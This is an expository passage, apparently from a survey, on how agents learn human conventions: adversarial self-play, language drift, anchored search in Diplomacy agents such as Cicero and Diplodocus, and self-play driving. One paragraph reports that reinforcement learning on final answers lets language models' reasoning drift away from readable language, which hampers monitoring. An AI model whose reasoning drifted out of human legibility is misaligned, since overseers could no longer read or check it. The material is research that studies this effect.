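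This experiment extends the method beyond breaking ties. In the previous section's two-action stag hunt, if two copies of the agent start with the same probability of hunting, one observation of hunting removes the basin of the safe equilibrium once λ is above ⅓. But the improvement depends on having hunters to observe, because data from a group that plays safe would steer the agent towards playing safe.

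### Observations without their context

Each of these observations pairs a situation with an action. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) point out in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* that the situation is often harder to record than the action. A French driver arriving in England can easily see that cars stay on the left, but can't see everything that English drivers are looking at or thinking about. The paper's method, *adversarial self-play*, therefore adds unpaired data, which are actions recorded without the situations that prompted them.

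The method adds a second network, the *discriminator*, which learns to tell the group's recorded actions from the agent's. The agent's training objective combines self-play, cloning of the paired data, and a reward when the discriminator classifies the agent's actions as the group's. A good discriminator can detect any difference in how often each action occurs, so the agent learns to match the group's overall pattern of behaviour.

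Tucker and colleagues count policies to show how much this narrows the search. With 12 equally common situations and three actions, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible policies. If the group uses each action a third of the time, the unpaired data leave 34,650 of them. If it uses one action in 10 situations and the other two in one each, only 132 remain. The data narrow the search most when the group's behaviour is lopsided. Driving is an extreme case, because if every recorded car is on the left, the only policy that fits is always keeping left.

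Knowing how often each action occurs is not enough to work out which action goes with which situation. Tucker and colleagues showed this with networks that compress images of handwritten digits into a code and then reconstruct the images from it. The code is the convention. Without paired data, a new network arranged its codes in clusters like those of the old one but assigned them to the wrong digits. Eight paired examples corrected this when the code had two dimensions. With a 32-dimensional code, adversarial self-play needed 32 paired examples to reconstruct images nearly as well as a network using its own code.

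The other two tests gave similar results. In one, a speaker guided a partner to a fixed target using messages of 128 numbers. Adversarial self-play did significantly better than observationally augmented self-play when both had two, three or four paired examples, but had little advantage with none or one. In the other, three networks with different identity numbers had to pull three levers in the order of those numbers, and adversarial self-play did better with four, six or eight examples. In every test, it matched the other methods at some point with half as much paired data. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial self-play, because it also had thousands of unpaired outputs in the first two tests. The method is useful where such outputs are easy to collect.

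Unpaired data can also do harm if the collection is small or unrepresentative, because the discriminator then penalises good actions that are missing from it. In the worst case, the collection contains a single action and the agent learns to do nothing else. Tucker and colleagues had this problem early on and addressed it by collecting more outputs and giving the discriminator less weight. The warning sign is that the agent fools the discriminator while its self-play score falls.

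### Which should come first

An engineer could also use the two kinds of training one after the other. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared the two orders in two signalling games. In the simpler game, a speaker described an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and a listener had to reconstruct it. In the harder one, the speaker described a photograph in English and the listener had to pick it out of ten.

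Training on all the data before any self-play worked better than the reverse order in both games. Lowe and colleagues give three reasons. First, inventing a language from scratch is difficult, because if nobody's messages mean anything, no one gains by listening to them or by choosing them carefully. Economists call this equilibrium *babbling*. Second, the languages that agents do invent are usually very unlike the target. Third, correcting an invented language word by word breaks it. Suppose self-play has settled on "1" for red and "2" for blue, while the group uses "1" for blue. Teaching the agent the group's meaning of "1" leaves it with two words for blue and none for red. Lowe and colleagues saw this kind of damage in a game with ten words. When the data came first, self-play assigned the remaining words to the remaining meanings.

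But in the photograph game, one block of supervised learning followed by one block of self-play did much worse than alternating between them. Each round of self-play usually lowered the agent's accuracy with English captions, and the next round of supervised learning raised it beyond its earlier level. With either 1,000 or 10,000 captions, alternating also beat supervised learning alone. Lowe and colleagues interpret self-play as a *regulariser*, which stops the agent from merely memorising its examples by requiring its language to work in the game as well. Observationally augmented self-play applies supervised learning and self-play at once, which is close to alternating between them very quickly.

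Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, found a way to make training work when self-play comes first. Their agent invents a language with its training partners, then learns a dictionary between that language and the group's from recordings of the group. It uses the dictionary to translate every message it sends or receives. Nothing overwrites the invented language, so this avoids the damage that Lowe and colleagues describe.

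The method was most useful when the recordings were incomplete. In a grid game with data from 100 episodes, both the translator and a cloned agent matched the original team. When Cope and McBurney kept only the recordings in which the agent to be replaced stood in the first two columns of the grid, the translator did as well as before and the clone did much worse. In a driving game, the clone overtook the translator once it had enough data, except when the map contained a pit that the recorded drivers had always avoided, because the clone had never seen how to get out. Cope and McBurney also collected 70 episodes from a person steering both cars and treated each car's movements as instructions from the other. When they played the game themselves, the translator's instructions helped them reach the goal, while the clone's were no better than random messages.

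### Language drift

The damage that self-play did to English in the photograph game is an example of *language drift*. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the gradual loss of a language's grammar and meaning in agents that learned from human text and then trained only to complete a task. It shows that starting inside the basin of the human convention may not be enough to keep agents there. Many nearby codes earn at least as much reward as English, so the reward gives the agents no reason to stay with English.

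Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured language drift with two translation programs. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Joint training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. Training only the second program, with the first frozen, raised the German score to 22.4, so most of the gain did not require drift.

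Adding a reward for probable English helped but could not ensure that a sentence meant the right thing. A fluent sentence about democracy would earn the reward even if the original was about elephants. A further reward for matching a picture of the scene brought the English score back to as much as 26.2 and raised the German score to about 28. In this game, the constraints that kept the language human also improved performance.

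Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested drifting speakers on people. A speaker described one of two similar pictures and a listener had to choose it, so guessing would succeed half the time. These are the percentages of correct choices by the listener that had trained with the speaker and by human listeners:

| Speaker | Own listener | Human listeners |
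|---|---|---|
| Language invented in self-play | 98 | 50 |
| Trained on human captions only | 77 | 78 |
| Captions, then self-play | 82 | 62 |
| Captions, then self-play with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
| Self-play chooses among sentences from a frozen caption model | 83 | 86 |

A *KL penalty* grows as one probability distribution over actions departs from another. Here it kept the speaker close to its original captioning policy and undid some of the damage from self-play, but people still understood its captions less well than those of a speaker trained without self-play. The best method used self-play to determine what the speaker said without changing its language.

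Even that did not remove every private convention. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a speaker that could only choose among captions written by people, so its English was always correct. When both agents could also adjust how they processed the pictures, the trained listener was right 96 per cent of the time, while human listeners were right 88 per cent of the time. In one case the speaker sent a caption about a boy having a hat, which was true of both pictures. The trained listener still chose correctly, because the pair had come to use that sentence for something more specific. They call this *pragmatic drift*. Checking grammar or accuracy would not reveal it, because the agents have changed only when they use a sentence.

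Lu and colleagues interrupt the drift by repeatedly copying the agent, training the copy on the task for a while, and then having the original imitate the copy's messages. In their experiments, the method reduced drift and improved task performance.

Drift also occurs in current language models that reason in text before answering. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that if training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without losing reward, whereas supervised training on a fixed set of examples limits how far it can move. They then trained three small models on school mathematics, five times with each method, and measured how well other models could guess the answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the models, reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow than supervised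 training did. The reasoning was also harder to follow for copies of the same model from other reinforcement learning runs, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction, as separate runs of a signalling game do. The third model showed almost no drift; it could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its first answer.

### When the assumptions fail

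Observationally augmented self-play relies on the group playing an equilibrium. The stag hunters had trained without any reward for plants, so they had no reason to pick one up on the way to the stag, and their policies were probably not exact best responses in the original game. The method still worked with them, so an approximate equilibrium can be enough. The method is harder to use with a group that is still changing. If its members hunt 60 per cent of the time in the two-action stag hunt, the equilibrium that best fits their behaviour is the unstable one in which everyone hunts with probability ⅔, but the best response to the group is to play safe every time.

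The ideal solution is also very sensitive to errors in the data. Imagine 100 observations from a country that drives on the right, one of which wrongly records a driver on the left. The equilibrium in which everyone keeps right and the one in which everyone keeps left both give this set of observations a probability of zero, so the most likely equilibrium is the one in which everyone tosses a coin to choose a side. The practical method tolerates such errors better. If λ is 1 and multiplies the average log-likelihood instead of the sum, two copies of the agent settle on keeping right about 99.5 per cent of the time, and annealing removes the remaining 0.5 per cent.

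Gaps in the observations are a more serious problem than occasional errors. Lerer and Peysakhovich sampled observations at regular intervals from the play of the agents that the newcomer would meet, and they had data on every member of the group. But a recording of traffic at a few junctions on a quiet afternoon might not cover the situations in which conventions differ. The agent would then settle on a convention for those situations through self-play, with no sign that it had guessed.

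The method also treats the group's convention as fixed, so an agent that joins a group with a poor convention learns to follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) considers partners that can follow several conventions but not all. It first trains partners that each follow one convention, then partners that can adapt to a limited set, and finally an agent that must do well with both kinds. This agent learns to try a better convention for a few rounds and to follow its partner's convention if the partner does not switch. When some conventions were worth more than others, it scored 10 to 50 per cent higher than earlier methods with adaptable partners. It scored up to 5 per cent lower with inflexible ones because it spent longer testing them. All the partners were simulated, and people might find the testing annoying or hard to interpret.

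Finally, Lerer and Peysakhovich considered only groups in which nobody has a reason to depart from cooperation, and they left groups with partly conflicting interests to future work. One difficulty is that threats may not appear in the data. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players using grim trigger and two using tit-for-tat produce the same record of unbroken cooperation. An agent that learns from this record can infer that something deters defection, but not whether one accidental defection would end cooperation for one round or for the rest of the game.

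Self-play can improve how agents perform with people even when the players' interests conflict, at least if the agents already speak people's language. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of the language model GPT-3.5 negotiate over books, hats and balls, and repeatedly trained the model on its own above-average conversations. When each player scored only its own items, the model's average result with human partners rose from 0.8 to 4.9 points. When both players received the combined total, it rose from 4.6 to 11.6. When one player's gain was the other's loss, training brought no improvement against a different model. Liao and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to fewer errors and more completed agreements, and saw little sign of better bargaining. Some of the skill remained specific to self-play. When each player scored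 only its own items, the trained model reached agreement with copies of itself in 96 per cent of games but with people in 77 per cent.

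## Diplomacy: anchoring self-play to human play

Lerer and other researchers at Facebook, now Meta, went on to study players with partly conflicting interests in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 *supply centres* on a map with 75 locations. A player who controls 18 wins. Each player starts with three or four units, which are armies and fleets. Every turn, all players write an order for each of their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring location, help an army cross water, or support another unit's hold or move. In the full game, players negotiate before each turn. In *no-press* Diplomacy they can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their orders.

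An attack on a defended location normally fails unless another unit supports it. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, but the two players must coordinate, because a support order works only if it names exactly the move that the other unit makes. Suppose France and England would both gain from driving Germany out of Belgium. If one attacks and the other supports the attack, Germany loses Belgium. If both attack or both support, nothing happens. Each division of roles is therefore an equilibrium of that turn. As with the dropped phone call, the players prefer different equilibria, because the attacker gets Belgium. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, point out that an agent that has learned one such equilibrium will do badly in a population that always plays another.

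When nobody wins outright, researchers usually score each player by squaring their number of centres and dividing by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66, 23 and 11 per cent. The scores always add up to 100 per cent, so seven equally good players average 14.3 per cent each, and Diplomacy is in effect a zero-sum game. But equilibria in zero-sum games are only guaranteed to be interchangeable when there are two players. With seven, two players can gain together at a third's expense, and the interaction between those two resembles the driving game.

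### Self-play from scratch

Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called *DORA* entirely by self-play, with no human games. A player may control up to 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each, so there can be more than 10²⁰ possible combinations on a single turn. DORA reduces each turn to a much smaller game:

1. One neural network proposes plausible combinations of orders for every player, and DORA keeps the likeliest.
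2. A second network estimates how well each player will do from each board that could result. These estimates are the payoffs of the smaller game.
3. DORA finds an approximate equilibrium of that game by *regret matching*, a learning rule that gives more probability to actions that would have earned more so far.
4. DORA usually plays the equilibrium policy, and then trains the first network to propose it and the second to predict its value.

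DORA also searches for good orders that the first network has missed. It takes a promising combination, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps the change if it does better against the current equilibrium. Random guessing would rarely find such orders. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues show, France is safe against all but two combinations of Austrian orders, and a random draw would find one of those two about once in a million tries.

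In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, which is much harder to play. Its average score, corrected for luck, was 78 per cent. DORA still only approximated an equilibrium, and an opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5 per cent of the time.

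The seven-player results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another. The comparison included SearchBot, an earlier agent that looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games, and a version of DORA's algorithm that also started from human games. These are the average scores of the single agent, in per cent:

| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-initialised agents |
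|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 11.0 | 7.5 and 3.2 (two separate runs) | 2.2 |
| Human-initialised agent | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below the 14.3 per cent average when playing against six copies of the other. A difference in strength alone can't explain this, because the stronger agent should have scored well above average. SearchBot's older network design doesn't explain its result either, because it did no better among DORAs after retraining with the newer design.

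The clearest evidence comes from the two runs of DORA, which differed only in their random numbers. The first scored 7.5 per cent against six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2 per cent against six copies of the first. Cross-play also failed in the driving game, but here the newcomer faces six partners who already share a convention. The scores are indirect evidence of multiple equilibria, because no theorem guarantees that DORA's method reaches an equilibrium with seven players. Even if a population defeats every outsider that researchers have tried, one of its players could still gain by deviating.

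### What a human starting point adds

The human-initialised agent used the same value-learning algorithm as DORA, but both its networks began by learning from human games. In its most successful version, the network that proposed orders in training games stayed fixed, so self-play changed only the estimates of how good each position was. Bakhtin and colleagues also stopped its training early. Among six SearchBots, it scored more than three times as much as DORA did. Among six DORAs, it scored only 3.2 per cent, so the human data had not made it better with every kind of partner. In stag hunt terms, the human games had moved it into a different basin of attraction.

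However, starting from human play does not keep an agent close to it. In 2019, Philip Paquette and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an agent that began as an imitation of human players. The agent became stronger among other self-play agents and weaker among imitations of people. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how often an agent's most likely order matched the one a person had given. DORA predicted 29.1 per cent of human orders, and the human-initialised agent predicted 37.8 per cent. This drift away from human play resembles the language drift described in the previous section.

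Imitation alone isn't a good solution either, because cloned policies play worse than the people they copy. Strong players plan ahead, and a network trained only to predict their next move learns little of this planning.

### A penalty for leaving human play

Jacob and colleagues combined the two with *piKL*, a method that searches for good orders but charges a price for departing from a cloned human policy. This fixed policy is called the *anchor*. Write τ(*a*) for the probability that it gives to action *a*, and π(*a*) for the agent's own probability. Write *Q*(*a*) for the expected reward from *a*, given what the others are doing. The agent maximises

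expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ), or Σ π(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)].

The second sum is a KL penalty like the one that kept speakers closer to human captions. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can bring no gain, so *Q*(*a*) − λ log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)] must be equal for all actions. Rearranging gives

π(*a*) = τ(*a*) e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one action earns λ more than another, its odds are e, or about 2.7, times what they were under the anchor. A very large λ reproduces the anchor, and a very small one gives almost all the probability to the action with the highest reward. An action that the anchor never takes stays at zero.

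The other players are also adjusting, so *Q* keeps changing. In each iteration of piKL, therefore, every player samples an action from its current policy, updates the average reward for each of its own actions against the others' sampled actions, and recomputes its policy. Early in the search, when these averages come from few samples, an extra term makes the players respond to them less strongly. As this term fades, the update approaches the formula above.

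Observationally augmented self-play also adds a reward term for matching human data, but that term covers only the situations in the observations. piKL's anchor, a policy cloned from human play, gives probabilities in every position, including ones no person has played, so piKL's results depend on how well the clone generalises.

### When an anchor decides the convention

A small example shows how strong the penalty has to be. Two allies can each attack in the north or south. Both receive 1 if they choose the same region and 0 otherwise, as in the driving game. In recorded games, people in this position went north 70 per cent of the time, so the anchor goes north with probability 0.7.

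If a partner goes north with probability *q*, north earns *q* and south earns 1 − *q*. The agent's own probability *p* of going north then satisfies

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (7/3) e^((2*q* − 1)/λ).

With λ at 1, the equation has only one solution in which each player responds to the other: both go north 81 per cent of the time. They reach it from any starting point. With λ at 0.1, there are two stable solutions. In one, both players almost always go north, and in the other, both go south 99.99 per cent of the time, even though people usually go north. Two copies that start out going north less than about 45 per cent of the time end up going south. With no penalty the boundary would be 50 per cent, so the anchor moves it only slightly.

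There is only one solution when λ is above ½ because each player's reply then changes by less than the other's play does. When *q* changes, *p* changes at the rate 2*p*(1 − *p*)/λ, which is at most 1/(2λ) and therefore below 1. The gap between any two starting points shrinks with every round of replies, so they all lead to the same solution, whatever the anchor. A smaller λ is enough when the anchor is lopsided. With a 70/30 split, the southern convention disappears once λ exceeds about 0.27.

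An anchor therefore determines which convention is learned only if the penalty is large enough relative to the payoffs. With a weaker penalty, the outcome still depends on where learning starts. piKL's first policy is between a uniform choice and the anchor, which puts it on the northern side in this example. But piKL learns from sampled actions, so an unlucky run of samples could move it to the southern side.

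If the penalty is too strong, the two players also copy people's inconsistency. At λ = 1, they choose the same region only 70 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.3, they do so 97 per cent of the time, and the southern convention is gone. An engineer can work out these effects for a game with two actions, but the stakes in Diplomacy change from turn to turn, so the same λ may be strong in one position and weak in another.

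Jacob and colleagues proved that, in any game, the KL divergence between the agent's average policy and the anchor eventually falls to at most *D*/λ, where *D* is an upper bound on the agent's reward. With rewards up to 1 and λ at 0.1, this limit is 10. But in the example, always going south has a divergence of only 1.2 from the 70/30 anchor, so the theorem does not rule it out. A second theorem, which applies only to two-player zero-sum games, puts the average policies close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, with a gap proportional to λ.

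In experiments on no-press Diplomacy, a small penalty made play both stronger and more human-like. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone against six clones. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 per cent more accurately. In games with players drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, piKL averaged a score of 32.9 per cent, against 31.3 for the best search agent without a penalty and 7.9 for the clone. The gain in strength over search without a penalty is small, and the larger benefit is that piKL plays more like a person.

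Jacob and colleagues found similar benefits from anchored search in the cooperative card game Hanabi. In chess, adding search to a model trained to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999 raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. This fits the idea that people plan, and that a model without planning fails to predict some of their moves.

### Modelling a population of players

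Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the single λ with a probability distribution in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. In their method, DiL-piKL, each player draws a value of λ on every round of the search. A player with a high λ follows human habits closely, and one with a low λ mostly maximises its score. The agent doesn't know which kind of player it is facing, so it prepares for a mixture of them.

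Suppose that half the players in the north–south game have λ = 1 and half have λ = 0.1. A population with only λ = 0.1 players could settle on going south. The mixed population can't, because the players with λ = 1 go north too often for the others to keep going south. Its only equilibrium has the λ = 1 players going north 84 per cent of the time and the λ = 0.1 players almost always going north. Players who stick to human habits can therefore determine the convention for players who care mainly about reward, if there are enough of them.

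The agent uses this mixture to predict the other players but plays a low λ itself, so that it can learn the human convention without reproducing human mistakes. In the example, an agent that copied the players with λ = 1 would match one of them 74 per cent of the time, while an agent that always went north would do so 84 per cent of the time. The other players don't know that the agent is unusually consistent, so the agent computes their policies as if it were an ordinary member of the population.

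Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built this way, drew λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 when predicting play, and used 0.0001 for its own orders. Scores run from 0 to 1. If one set of orders is worth 0.001 more than another, λ = 0.1 raises its odds by 1 per cent, while λ = 0.0001 multiplies them by about 22,000. On the first turn, Diplodocus used higher values so that its openings would be as varied as people's.

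The same search also replaced DORA's regret matching in self-play. The anchor stayed fixed throughout training, so the network that estimates the value of a position learned what happens when play continues in a human but competent way. Two versions differed in their training values of λ, which were 0.0001 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-High.

Bakhtin and colleagues proved that a DiL-piKL player's average regret goes to zero in any game, counting the penalty as part of the payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, this brings the players' average policies to an equilibrium of the penalised game. They also proved that the latest policies in such a game converge to a unique equilibrium, whereas in ordinary self-play the latest policies often fail to converge. Neither convergence result carries over to seven players, where low regret implies only that no player would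 have done better by sticking to one fixed policy against the others' recorded play. In the north–south game with λ at 0.1, both conventions meet that condition.

### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 no-press games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Every game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid participants by the hour, which removed one incentive to collude. Besides the two versions of Diplodocus and DORA, the tournament included BRBot, which learns a best response to cloned human players. Each agent played 50 games:

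| Agent | Average score | Elo rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, so the true averages could easily be several points higher or lower. The 14-point difference between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error of about 5 points, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The 4-point difference between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error. The tournament is good evidence that human data helped, but it can't show that anchoring is better than a best response to a clone. It also can't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, because the second-ranked player was a person who averaged 25 per cent, plus or minus 6, over 13 games.

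The evidence against BRBot comes mainly from a much larger set of games among artificial agents. Diplodocus-Low scored 29 per cent in those games, Diplodocus-High 28 and BRBot 18, each with a standard error of about 1. BRBot trains as if everyone else were the clone, so it can learn to rely on blunders that the clone makes and people usually don't. Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked one of the two Diplodocus versions as the strongest agent and one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

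DORA's score of 13 per cent is close to an average participant's. A lack of tactical skill probably doesn't explain this score, because the same method had beaten top players against a single opponent. In games with six people, DORA had to work with partners who did not share its conventions.

Measurements during training support this explanation. Bakhtin and colleagues checked the agents' predictions against about 630 human games held out from the clone's training. As self-play continued, DORA moved further from human play, and so did an unanchored agent that had started from human games. Diplodocus-High became much stronger against six humanlike agents while predicting human orders nearly as well as before. An agent that plays better than people must sometimes disagree with them, so lower accuracy alone does not show that an agent plays worse. But the unanchored agents also scored far worse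 against the humanlike agents, which suggests that many of their departures from human play were not improvements.

Diplodocus did depart from human habits when this gave it an advantage. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. This left its western border weak, but most French players did not attack because they didn't see a naval Germany as a threat. In another game, Diplodocus as Italy moved into one of Zijlstra's Austrian home centres, which people often treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's, although the support had no tactical purpose. Experienced players use such orders to signal friendship, and Zijlstra began to cooperate. These are one player's recollections, but they show an agent using a human signal as well as strategies that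 people avoid.

### Adding conversation

Later in 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) extended the approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in private. Their agent, Cicero, learned from 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included conversations.

Cicero plans its moves and writes its messages in separate steps. A planning system based on piKL chooses orders for Cicero to give and orders for it to seek from the other player. A language model trained on human messages then writes a message that fits this plan, and filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Self-play trained the choice of orders but never the wording, much as in the most successful method from the picture game.

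Cicero's clone predicts a player's orders from the board and its conversation with that player, so a new message changes the anchor, and therefore the prediction Cicero uses in planning. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and pulls back too. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90 per cent chance of an attack and attacks first. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero's units leave two important positions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps those units in place, because moving them would make it too vulnerable.

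piKL also gives Cicero some protection against lies. Cicero has no separate lie detector during play. It predicts that people will do what they have said unless breaking their word would bring them enough reward to outweigh the penalty for leaving the anchor. As in Diplodocus, λ is smaller for Cicero's own orders than for its predictions of others, so it can choose orders that people would rarely give in its position.

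Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiations, against 82 opponents who did not know they were playing with an AI. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. The league did not include a version of Cicero without the anchor, so these results don't show how much anchoring contributed compared with the language model or the search. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 analysis by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy and much less to better communication.

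### Agents built on language models

Newer Diplomacy agents start from general language models pretrained on human writing. For *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) generated games with DipNet, which imitates human players, and still used piKL, with DipNet as the anchor, to compute the policy their agent should learn. They then trained a language model to reproduce that policy, choosing orders for one unit at a time. With 1.5 per cent as much training data as Cicero, DipLLM averaged a score of 23.0 per cent in a pool of agents in the no-press game, while Cicero averaged 20.8. Neither agent used search while playing.

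All of DipLLM's partners were artificial, so the result doesn't measure how well it would cooperate with people. Xu and colleagues proved that their training target leads to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and they argue that such results can carry over to games with more players. Search of this kind has produced strong play in those larger games, but DORA shows that separate runs may still be unable to play together.

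Duffy and colleagues had off-the-shelf language models play the full game from a text description of the board, without specialised training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small. The larger models did best, though 6 to 14 per cent of orders were invalid. How the models played depended heavily on their prompts. Increasingly aggressive prompts reduced the share of hold orders from one model, Mistral-Small, from 58.9 to 24.1 per cent. When Devstral-Small played France, the most aggressive prompt raised its wins from three in ten games to nine. Training on general human text had evidently not fixed how these models would play. Because all six opponents were copies of one model, a high score may also partly reflect how well a model suited that opponent.

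Other researchers have returned to training on the game itself. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models that learned the full game by reinforcement learning, with an algorithm that compares groups of games played from the same starting conditions. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) compares an agent called COS-PLAY with GPT-5.4. In the game it analyses, COS-PLAY ordered a fleet in Apulia to support one in the Ionian Sea in 12 of 20 steps. It grew to six centres while GPT-5.4 stayed at five for 13 phases. A single comparison can't show that repeating the order caused the difference, and an order that works well with one group of players may fail if others respond differently.

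Predicting what the other players will do remains difficult even for recent models. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) tested how well models predict the next board in human no-press games. When given everyone's orders, GPT-6-Sol got the whole board right 40.5 per cent of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which Ni and colleagues had trained on such games, did so 65.1 per cent of the time. When the models were given only one player's orders, these figures fell to 7.5 and 20.8 per cent. With only one player's orders, no model did better on turns when units move and fight than a simple rule that carries out that player's orders and assumes nobody else does anything.

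This test is strict because one misplaced unit makes the whole board wrong, but the errors also affected decisions. Ni and colleagues let an agent choose among up to ten sets of orders by predicting the result of each. When the other players' orders were available, the agent gained more centres as it was given more sets to choose from. Without them it gained almost nothing, although the model predicted larger and larger gains, because the agent was choosing the orders whose results the model overestimated most. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a range of possible actions by other players instead of a single guess, as piKL and its successors already do.

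## Simulated driving: how much human data is needed

Researchers who train driving agents have used far less human data than Cicero's designers did, and a 2026 study measured how the benefit changes between ten minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving. Researchers want human data for both driving and Diplomacy because both are mixed-motive games. On the road, nobody wants a crash, but each driver at a merge would rather go first. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes have come in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving is probably general-sum.

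Cornelisse and colleagues note that an agent rewarded only for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road could learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, write that copies of one agent may pass much closer to each other than people would find comfortable, because each can predict how the other will react. Discounting also encourages haste. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, arriving five seconds later reduces the value of the reward by about 40 per cent.

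### Writing the conventions into the reward

One remedy is to reward the missing behaviour directly. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days in a simulator called GIGAFLOW and learned without recordings of human driving. The reward has nine terms, for goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward progress, reversing, red lights and time. The lane term includes a preference for the designated direction of travel, which the agents can see on the map. The designers therefore chose the side of the road, so the agents did not have to settle on one through self-play.

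The weights on these terms vary at random between agents, and each agent sees only its own weights. An agent has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. Up to 5 per cent of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes brake for no reason. This variety discourages an agent from relying on its partners to be exactly like itself.

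The resulting policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one of them it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and its fault. The other cars in that test followed recorded human routes, but the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, controlled their speed. The policy also averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but in traffic where it drove every car. Neither test measured how the policy would share a junction with people.

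Without this variety, a more detailed reward may not help an agent drive with unfamiliar partners. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a policy by self-play for 100 billion steps. It caused almost no collisions among copies of itself but about ten times as many in IDM traffic, and further training did not steadily close the gap. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane position widened it. They credit GIGAFLOW's random weights with narrowing the gap, but note that the designer must then find good ranges for the weights.

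The reward also has to cover every rule that matters. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) applied a similar approach to a map of Tartu in Estonia, without rewarding agents for giving way. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, so the agents had settled on some way of deciding who goes first, but it was not the human one, since the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the result of only one encounter.

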